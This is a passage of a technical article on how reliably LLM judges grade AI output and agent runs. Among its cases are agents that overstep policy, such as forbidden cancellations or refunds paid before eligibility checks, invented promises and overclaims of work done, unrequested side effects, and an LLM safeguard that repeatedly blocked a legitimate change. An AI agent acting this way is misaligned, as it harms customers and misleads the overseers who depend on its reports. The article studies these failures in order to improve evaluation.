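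Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias, and writing the rubric as prose made it about 20% stronger. The most effective prompt added worked examples at both ends of the scale, which reduced the bias by about a third. Changing the temperature didn't help, and more reasoning effort gave no reliable improvement.

Averaging scores over ten runs with different rubric orders improved correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with ten runs in the usual order. Random orders worked about as well as perfectly balanced ones. A developer can get most of the benefit by shuffling the rubric three to five times. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

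For 15% to 41% of prompts, averaging scores over different orders also changed which of the four responses scored highest. Some of these changes may only be broken ties. In a fixed order, the judge gives whole-number scores that hardly vary between runs, so several responses can tie for first place, but averages over different orders rarely tie.

### The order of criteria

Xu and colleagues also had judges score several criteria in one prompt, six for the stories and four for the summaries, and varied the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the criterion's position significantly affected its score. For example, Qwen3.5-9B scored stories about 0.8 points higher for engagement when that criterion came first than when it came fourth.

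Averaging scores over different orders of the criteria improved agreement with people in 6 of 12 cases. Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes the order. Neither dataset in this test had references, so the effect is unknown for a judge like CTFJudge, which rates six factors against an expert's solution.

### Reversing the scale

A rubric also assigns a number to each description. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed these numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", to test whether they influence judges. They then subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back. If a judge follows the descriptions, its converted score should match its original score.

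Judges also vary when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal rubric twice and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}},$$

where *A*<sub>floor</sub> is the share of identical scores in the two normal runs and *A*<sub>flip</sub> is the share that stay the same after reversal. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 look equally robust at first, with 80.8% and 81.9% of scores unchanged by reversal. But Gemma repeated 97.7% of its scores in the second normal run and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversal therefore cost Gemma 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4 only 4.

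The audit covered seven judges and five benchmarks. Reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations, by more than two points in 30 of them. GPT-4o-mini's agreement fell by 25 points on SummEval. On BiGGen Bench, reversing the scale changed which system two of the seven judges ranked first.

These differences may include some position bias. If the prompt still lists the scores from 1 to 5, reversing their meanings moves the best description from the end of the list to the beginning. But on SummEval, reversal lowered GPT-OSS-120B's result by more than Qwen3.5-27B's (8 points versus 3), even though Xu and colleagues had found less position bias in GPT-OSS-120B. This suggests that the numbers themselves also have an effect, though the two studies used different prompts and settings.

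For six of the seven judges on SummEval, scores for whether a summary is consistent with its source article were the least affected. Scores for coherence and relevance were affected more. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check the work against an external text, though they note exceptions. If they're right, a reference should help too, but they didn't compare judges with and without one.

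Averaging the scores from both directions improved agreement with human ratings of individual responses in 13 of 14 cases and accuracy on pairs in 17 of 21. These results compare two runs with one, so some of the improvement may come from averaging itself, which also breaks ties.

### Leniency

A lenient judge accepts work when it should be in doubt. Thakur and colleagues describe leniency with a simple model. A judge decides correctly with probability *P<sub>c</sub>*. Otherwise it says "correct" with probability *P*<sub>+</sub>, whether or not the answer is right. The shares of correct and wrong answers that it accepts are then

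$$a = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+, \qquad b = (1-P_c)P_+.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$P_c = a - b, \qquad P_+ = \frac{b}{1-P_c}.$$

The hypothetical refund judge that accepted eight of ten wrong runs has a *P<sub>c</sub>* of 0.18 and a *P*<sub>+</sub> of about 0.97, meaning that it rarely judges a run on its merits and almost always accepts when it doesn't.

The table applies the model to some of the judges in Thakur and colleagues' test, all of which had reference answers. The error rates are calculated from the two probabilities.

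| Judge | *P<sub>c</sub>* | *P*<sub>+</sub> | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | Under 1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Most of the judges were lenient even when they had a reference answer, but JudgeLM was strict. Llama 2 70B accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure", and several judges sometimes rejected an exact copy of the reference answer.

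The model treats every verdict outside *P<sub>c</sub>* as random with fixed odds, but judges' errors follow patterns. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that left out part of the required information. If an agent's wrong answers were mostly incomplete ones, the judge would accept far more than 9% of them.

Newer data from Sun and colleagues' planning test suggest that a reference can reduce false acceptances without making the judge stricter in cases of doubt. By the formulas above, adding the reference raised Gemini 3 Pro's *P<sub>c</sub>* from 0.59 to 0.83, while its *P*<sub>+</sub> went from 0.75 to 0.83. The judge decided correctly more often with the reference, but when it didn't, it was at least as likely to accept the work as without the reference.

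### Longer and more polished work

Most judges score longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from doctors and rank one another's answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher out of eight, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the prompt. This effect isn't all bias, since a longer answer can be more complete.

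A better test is to add words to an answer known to be worse, as Jayarao and colleagues did with pairs that had verifiable solutions. Qwen3-4B's consistency score was 74% without reasoning and 83% with it, its lowest score on any of the biases they tested. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found that judges of text and images were more vulnerable to extra words than to changes of order.

Not all judges prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its main title with Thakur and colleagues' paper, found that Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers. Claude and GPT-4o penalized filler but still rewarded longer answers when they were more complete.

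A reference can remove a judge's preference for more elaborate answers when the answer is easy to check. *To Jev or Not to Jev* used RM-Bench, which includes pairs whose wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one. On those pairs, judges that generate text lost 9 to 19 percentage points of accuracy. Kev-4B, one of the fast decision models compared with them, lost 26 points when choosing between two answers and 12 when scoring each answer separately. With a reference, Kev-4B no longer lost accuracy on these pairs and instead gained 1.9 points. *To Jev or Not to Jev* attributes this to the change of task, since the model then only has to check whether the final answer matches the reference.

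That explanation doesn't apply to judging an agent's path, where extra steps may be either padding or useful checks. BabelJudge's length test could measure this, but it has no published results for agents.

Confident wording can also sway a judge. If the reference is "The refund went to the original card", then "The refund has definitely gone to your original card" and "I think the refund went to your original card" both contain the right fact. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests this by varying whether the wording expresses certainty or doubt in 2,000 answers, each with a reference and a human verdict. A developer could vary an agent's final messages in the same way, as long as the task doesn't require the agent to report how certain it is.

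### A judge's own model family

A judge that ranks its own model's answers first may simply be right that they are the best. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. For each answer, they subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven judges:

$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j$$

Here *r<sub>j</sub>* is the rank model *j* gives its own answer, and *r<sub>k</sub>* is the rank another judge *k* gives that answer. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and its own model ranks it third, *D* is 1.

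All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in the rankings. GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest preference, at 2.94 places, and Qwen3.8-27B the weakest, at 0.32. Qwen still ranked most other answers above its own, so its bias would not have shown up in a count of wins.

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers only 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, but the other judges already placed them about second on average, which left little room to rank them higher. Claude Opus 5 ranked them above 99.4% of the alternatives. The small difference therefore doesn't show that it is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol.

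Hiding the models' names isn't enough to prevent self-preference. The judges in the main test showed this bias without seeing any names, and revealing the names slightly reduced it. Removing the rubric made little difference. Judges also favored answers from their own model family by an average of 1.27 places, but this average includes each judge's own answers.

None of these judges had a reference answer, and the physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A model might rank its own answer higher because the same medical assumptions shaped both the answer and the ranking, and those assumptions could be right.

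Pombal and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" or passing a software test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly accepted its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly accepted unrelated models' failures. On programming problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the denominator of its ratio is small. It may overlook its own bugs because the misunderstanding that caused them also affects its judgment. On instructions such as "no commas", the bias was clear for only two of the twelve judges.

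The most direct test of whether references affect self-preference used image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score all the captions, with and without human-written references. They measured how much each model's scores for its own captions differed from the other judges' scores. All 12 models favored their own captions under both conditions.

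| Judge | Self-preference without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.86 | 2.62 |

References seem to help some judges and harm others, but the measure can't show whether they reduce self-preference overall. Koyama and colleagues rescale the scores so that the differences between judges always have the same spread. If references halved every judge's bias, the numbers in the table would not change.

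A panel of judges from different model families is a more reliable remedy for self-preference. Koyama and colleagues combined five models and reduced the self-preference measure from 1.08 for GPT-4o alone to 0.15, while agreement with people stayed similar. Pombal and colleagues also found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

A reference written by a language model could also introduce this kind of preference. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced many of the references in the Agent Planning Benchmark, and plans by related models may resemble them more closely. If so, a judge that relies on those references would favor those models even if the judge came from another family. A developer can check for this by grading the same runs against references written by people or by another model family and seeing whether the ranking of the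 agents changes.

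## Faults in a run that the judge does not notice

Even a judge without these biases would accept the pay-first refund if its prompt contained only the customer's request and the agent's last message, because that message doesn't show the order of the tool calls. To catch a fault, a judge needs evidence of it in its input and instructions that make it look for that kind of fault. Mohammadi tested these two conditions separately with the simulated refund desk described earlier.

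### 400 runs with known faults

A script that follows the desk's written procedure produced the clean runs. A program then altered one step of a clean run and replayed it, so that the tools responded to the altered calls. The refund tool, like a real payment service, pays out even if the agent has skipped the eligibility check. Because the program inserted each fault, the correct label for every run is known without human graders.

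The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults. Two judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 14B, and both had the written procedure but no reference solution. The reply-only judge saw the request and the agent's final reply, and decided whether the reply resolved the request. The step judge saw the whole run and had instructions to check each step. The table shows their recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags.

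| Fault | Does the final reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds more than the check authorized | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% | 96% |
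| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |

The reply-only judge could not have detected the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, because its prompt for each faulty run was identical to its prompt for the clean run. Its recall of 34% to 76% on these faults came from flagging certain replies whether or not the run behind them was faulty.

### Paired discrimination

Mohammadi exposes this with paired discrimination, which is how often a judge flags faulty runs minus how often it flags their clean originals:

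$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i') - f(x_i)\right]$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>*′ is a faulty run, *x<sub>i</sub>* is its clean original, and *f* is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. The invented counts below are for 50 runs with a refund but no identity check, and the 50 clean runs they came from.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean originals flagged | Paired discrimination |
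|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 |
| Sees every step | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Flags everything | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

If the judges were ranked by recall alone, the one that flags everything would come first and the other two would tie. Paired discrimination is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a judge that can't tell faulty runs from clean ones.

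In Mohammadi's test, the reply-only judge graded 151 pairs of a clean run and a faulty version with the same reply. It gave both runs the same verdict in every pair, so its paired discrimination on these faults was zero. The step judge flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of 1. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same step-checking prompt flagged 397 of the 400 runs, with a recall of 99% but a paired discrimination of about zero.

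Subtracting an overall false-alarm rate doesn't work as well as pairing, because false-alarm rates can differ by type of run. An eligibility check can be wrongly skipped only in runs that end in a refund. The reply-only judge had 74% recall on that fault, but it also flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund (68%). Subtracting its 33% false-alarm rate across all clean runs would suggest a difference of 41 percentage points. That overall rate is lower partly because the judge flagged none of the 50 clean runs where the agent correctly passed on a case because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else.

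These false alarms would make the reply-only judge nearly useless. If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. The step judge's flags would be much more reliable, but 100 clean runs are too few to measure how reliable they would be. Its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, in which case only 55% of its flags would be correct.

Giving the reply-only judge a reference solution would not raise its paired discrimination on these four faults, because both prompts in each pair would get the same reference and would still be identical.

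### What the instructions make the judge check

The two judges differed in both their input and their task. To separate the effects, Mohammadi ran all four combinations of input and task on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged. The table shows paired discrimination.

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

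When the judge was not shown the agent's steps, its instructions made no difference. When it was shown the steps but told to assess only the reply, it still noticed many faults. It flagged all 100 runs with a skipped eligibility check or a wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 with an invented product and 6 of the 50 in which the agent never read the policy. It flagged none of the clean originals. A judge may therefore overlook a fault that is plainly in its prompt if its instructions tell it to assess something else.

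The step judge also missed faults because it rarely compared the final reply with the tool results. In one reply, the agent claimed to have canceled a subscription linked to the order, although no subscription appeared in the tool results. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Across the runs, it caught all eight promises of an apology voucher but only 1 of the 42 other invented promises. A developer could add a separate instruction to check every claim in the reply against the tool results, though Mohammadi didn't test one.

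These results show which faults a judge can catch, but not how common the faults are. In the earlier experiment, where the model handled 60 requests itself, the rule-checking program failed 13 runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. In the seven that the step judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the request. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the program had passed. The program cannot detect two of the faults in the test set, reading the order instead of the policy and inventing a promise, so the agent may have committed those in the 60 runs too.

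### Forbidden changes on τ²-bench

A judge can also miss a fault when the evidence is in its input, because it lacks, or doesn't apply, the rule that makes the action wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline customer who asks an agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. An LLM judge passed the run, although the cancellation call was in its input.

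Im ran two agent models on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, under four sets of safeguards and with three repetitions, for a total of 2,160 runs. Four graders scored every run:

- τ²-bench's own end-state check, which compares the final database and required actions with the answer key
- a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, that saw the conversation and tool calls
- the same judge with the company's policy added to its prompt
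- a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database and whether the task called for a change

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict on 98.2% of runs when it graded them twice, but agreed with the end-state check on only 56.2%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the check failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that the check passed.

To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict. With the sample weighted to represent all the runs, the end-state check agreed with their labels on task success 82% of the time, the rule 77%, the judge with the policy 62% and the judge without it 58%.

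The labels confirmed 11 forbidden writes, which are database changes the agent should not have made. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it had the policy. Long conversations had been cut to fit the judge's prompt, so Im repeated the test with the full text and added two stronger models. The table shows these results and how many fully correct runs each grader wrongly failed.

| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
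|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| End-state check | 0 | 9 |

The policy hardly affected the weaker judges, but it led GPT-5.6 Sol to reject nearly everything. Eleven cases are too few to estimate rates precisely. For example, Sol missed six of the eleven without the policy, which is compatible with a true miss rate from about 23% to 83%.

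Sol may also have made fewer errors than the last column suggests. The two labelers had agreed to count a run as compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes along the way. A judge that applies every procedural rule will reject some of these runs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives examples from the older τ-bench, where GPT-6 Sol judged that an agent had carried out the customer's request but rejected the run because the agent had sent a message and a tool call in the same turn, which the policy prohibits. Whether this is a false rejection depends on which rules the developer wants to enforce, so the judge's prompt should list the violations serious enough to fail a run, such as paying before an identity check in the refund example.

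The simple rule did well on forbidden writes because it was designed to detect them, but it can't replace a judge. The labelers found 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database, and the rule caught only 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The rule would accept both a $600 refund for the $60 kettle and the pay-first refund. The end-state check would catch only the $600 refund. Im cites a separate study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

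### What this means for a judge with a reference

None of Im's judges had a reference solution, so the study doesn't show how often a reference-based judge would miss a forbidden write. Such a judge would probably miss fewer. A reference for the airline task would contain no cancellation, so a cancellation in the candidate would stand out, and the simple rule caught all 11 forbidden writes using only this kind of information from the answer key. The judges of tool arguments described earlier also relied heavily on the correct value in their prompt.

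Two of the findings should still concern anyone who uses a reference-based judge. A judge can be highly consistent and often wrong, so running it repeatedly can't replace checking its verdicts against correct labels. A judge may also fail to apply a rule that is in its prompt, as the weaker judges did when they were given the policy. The same could happen with a reference whose steps don't explain why the agent must refuse.

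Missing evidence can cause false rejections too. One of Im's safeguards was an LLM that checked each proposed change before the agent could make it. In one run, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, repeatedly giving the reason that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. The safeguard received only the first 800 characters of a tool result, and the order's status began at character 950. It could have checked the status itself if it had been able to open the order record.

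### Judges that gather evidence

Some judges can do this. You and colleagues call them agentic judges and describe their work as a loop:

$$s_{t+1} = u\big(s_t, a_t, \Omega(a_t)\big), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The state *s<sub>t</sub>* contains the work under evaluation and everything the judge has found so far. The judge chooses a check *a<sub>t</sub>* according to its policy *π*, the check returns a result Ω(*a<sub>t</sub>*), and *u* adds that result to the state. When the judge stops checking, it bases its verdict on the final state. For the refund, the judge could query the payment records and find a failed transfer that the trajectory doesn't show.

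The checks depend on the kind of work. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use agents, has a judge that opens the files an agent produced, views images one at a time and reviews the trajectory. The judge in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) can run code in the research agent's environment. If a claimed result looks suspicious and the judge can't verify it by reading, it repeats the calculation, provided that takes little compute. This can reveal faults that may not show in the agent's account of its work, such as a wrong unit or test data that leaked into training.

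*AJ-Bench* measured how much access to tools helps judges, using 516 trajectories from web research, file, database and office tasks. For all but the research tasks, it restored the environment to its state at the end of the run so that the judge could inspect it. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 from 59% to 72% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64% to 77%. DeepSeek with tools outscored every judge without them, including larger models. But tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks from 70% to 63%.

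F1 doesn't show which kind of error the tools prevented. The table gives DeepSeek's error rates on five of the seven types of task.

| Type of task | Failed work accepted, without tools | Failed work accepted, with tools | Successful work rejected, without tools | Successful work rejected, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth web research | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
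| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Presentations | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

Most of the improvement came from the judges rejecting successful work less often. False acceptances became less common on the database and spreadsheet tasks, but DeepSeek still accepted about half of the failed file tasks, and it accepted more failed web research than before. These judges were therefore better at confirming good work than at noticing faults.

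DeepSeek misread a tool's output in about 56% of its errors on the file tasks, and in 37% it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Failing to use a tool was a minor cause. One task told the agent to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, and the agent left one copy of each where it was. The judge verified this and recognized that the instruction could mean every copy, but accepted the run because the agent's interpretation was defensible. In another case, the agent tried to fix a bug but changed the wrong part of the program, and the judge read the whole file without noticing the bug. Both judges had enough evidence of what the agent had done but didn't know the correct result. A reference solution could have supplied it, so tools and references are best used together.

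### More ways to read the same record

Tools that only let the judge search a record it could otherwise read in one prompt help less consistently. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested judges on recordings of people doing long computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps. For each task, they also recorded a person following a slightly different instruction, then swapped the two instructions to create convincing failures. The judges had no reference solution and saw only the screenshots and the log of actions, either all at once or by using tools to open selected files.

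On the 528 hardest cases, tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9% but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed. The judges without tools, which received everything at once, saw smaller screenshots, so image quality may explain part of GPT-5.5's gain. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared agentic judges on human-preference benchmarks.

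Withholding evidence from the judge had a large effect. When it was given only the instruction and the final screenshot, its balanced accuracy was 49.1%, about the same as guessing. When it was given the instruction and the full action log but no screenshots, its balanced accuracy was 57.7%.

Unwanted side effects were the hardest failures to identify. In one recording, the person completed the requested project update but also posted it to an all-staff channel. Claude Opus 4.7 passed this run because the requested work was there. GPT-5.5 identified 78% of the failures to achieve a task's main goal but only 24% of the harmful side effects, and no other tool-using judge identified more than about 12% of the side effects. A failure counted as identified only if the judge named its type, so the judges may have rejected more of the runs under another label. Judges that look only for the requested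 result are likely to miss side effects, so the prompt should also tell them to look for actions that nobody requested.

### The cost of gathering evidence

In the same tests, GPT-5.5 with tools made an average of 19 tool calls and read about 514,000 tokens per recording, which cost $0.40. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.66 per recording. These amounts are small for a single run but add up when a developer grades thousands of runs during training.

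Gathering evidence can take much longer without costing much more. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), an early paper on the method, reports that its judge graded a set of software projects in 118 minutes for $30.58, while an ordinary LLM judge took 11 minutes and cost $29.63. The costs were close because the agentic judge selected what to read, while the ordinary one received far more text. Three human graders needed 86.5 hours.

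Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that text in a judge's input can sway its verdict even after the judge has gathered the right evidence. That input includes the candidate's own text.

When a developer knows in advance which evidence matters, a program can fetch it and add it to an ordinary judge's prompt. For the refund, the evidence is the payment record and the order of the tool calls. An agentic judge is more useful when the necessary checks depend on what the agent did, as they do in research and software projects.

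## Whether the same work gets the same score twice

A judge with all the evidence it needs can still grade the same refund run twice and accept it only once. A repeated verdict can change for four reasons:

- The model chooses its words partly at random.
- Its calculations can vary even when that randomness is off.
- The provider replaces or updates the model.
- Someone changes the code around the model.

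A judge can give the same work different verdicts minutes apart because its wording is partly random and its calculations vary. The effects of new models and new code usually appear as differences between scores from different months.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then uses those probabilities to draw one at random. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token instead. Norman and colleagues cite tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

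Suppose a judge accepts a borderline run with probability *p* = 0.7. Two gradings disagree if the judge accepts the run once and rejects it once, in either order:

$$2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

The judge therefore contradicts itself on 42% of repeat pairs. A majority of three accepts the run if all three votes accept it or exactly two do:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

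| Votes per verdict | Chance that the majority accepts | Chance that two such verdicts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 3 | 78% | 34% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% |
| 11 | 92% | 14% |

As with the five-vote judge described earlier, more votes improve accuracy only if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. If this run should fail, taking the majority of eleven votes raises the chance of wrongly accepting it from 70% to 92%.

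An average over a benchmark can hide runs that the judge scores inconsistently. If two gradings differ on about 40% of 20 such runs and always match on the other 80, they differ on only about 8% of all 100 runs.

### Calculations that vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 usually doesn't make a judge fully repeatable in practice, though in theory it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a Thinking Machines blog post by Horace He, explains why.

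Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers to calculate each token's probability, and the provider's server does this for several users' requests together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each of the chip's processing cores can add up whole lists by itself. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a list among several cores and then add their subtotals. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. As a result, the probabilities for the same prompt depend slightly on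 how busy the server is.

Such a small change matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. It can then change which token is most probable, and everything the model writes afterward builds on a different text. Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

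Jev, a decision model, can give different probabilities on a repeat run without changing its verdict. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, it judged 50 pairs of answers twice and made the same choice both times on every pair, although its probabilities were exactly equal for only 36% of them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev checked answers against rubric items five times, and every verdict that changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

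The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With software that did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The software was also slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

This remedy works only for one type of chip at a time. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and version of the chips also change a model's output, especially for models that reason at length. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that gives identical results on different chips by restricting the arithmetic to standardized operations.

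A developer who runs an open model can install such software, but one who uses a hosted judge depends on the provider. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) sent the same prompts to the same open model through two hosting routes, with random sampling off, and got different verdicts on 22% of 279 cases. The differences weren't purely random, since the verdict changed from taking a side to "conflicting" in 28 cases and the other way in only 5.

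### How often judges repeat their verdicts

Measured rates vary widely. Unlike the flip rates reported earlier, they come from repeating exactly the same prompt.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, with a fixed model version. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of paired chatbot answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Evaluators therefore have to measure repeatability for each judge.

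Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found much more variation with GPT-4.1 on a newer version of Arena-Hard, also at temperature 0 and with a fixed model version. Between two runs, 21.2% of the 500 comparisons switched among win, tie and loss. This is partly because each result averages two verdicts on a five-level scale, so a small change in one verdict can create or break a tie. The changes were concentrated in close comparisons. When an earlier run had ended in an exact tie, 43% of results changed, compared with about 5% when the judge had a strong preference.

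The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100, because the changes mostly canceled out. Between the first two runs, 56 comparisons moved toward one model and 49 toward the other. Because other models had similar scores, these small changes in the overall score still moved the tested model's rank, which was 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in three identical runs.

When Yorke told the judge to give only a label, without reasoning first, the share of changed results fell to between 2% and 7%. This fits the rounding explanation, because a short output gives the judge fewer chances to diverge. But the label-only judge also declared ties in 43.5% of comparisons, up from 18.5%. Yorke didn't test which version was more accurate, so repeatability alone isn't a good reason to remove the reasoning.

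*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has the most relevant measurement for agents. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads runs in which the agent didn't examine all the files it should have, and decides whether the agent admitted this, didn't mention it or claimed to have read everything. The judge graded each of 774 runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Resampling the verdicts changed the study's main rates by less than one percentage point.

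### What repetition cures

Majority voting helps when a judge's errors vary from one grading to the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models check each news summary three times for consistency with its source article. The table shows balanced accuracy against human labels.

| Judge | One run, on average | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
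| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting added one to two and a half points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off makes judges worse, but the drops are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that turning it off makes a single verdict easier to repeat but no more accurate.

Closer cases need more votes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated 29 comparisons of similarly good answers 50 times each with two small OpenAI models at temperature 1. A single vote matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 votes on average, but the 15 least stable comparisons needed 15 votes to reach even 90%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between votes, so some of this instability is position bias.

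Averaging does the same for numerical scores. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 20 plans for a space mission five times each. The reliability of a single grading was 0.748, where 1 would mean that repeated scores were identical. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* gradings:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}, \qquad r_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.748}{1 + 4 \times 0.748} = 0.937$$

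This matches the paper's figure for the average of five. The figure measures only how consistently the judge scores the same work, not whether the scores are right.

Since most verdicts are stable, a developer could have the judge vote three times on each run and collect more votes only when those three disagree.

### What repetition leaves in place

Repetition doesn't remove bias, the part of the error that stays the same each time. If a judge's scores are wrong by *b* points on average and repeated scores for the same work vary with standard deviation *s*, the typical error of an average of *n* gradings is

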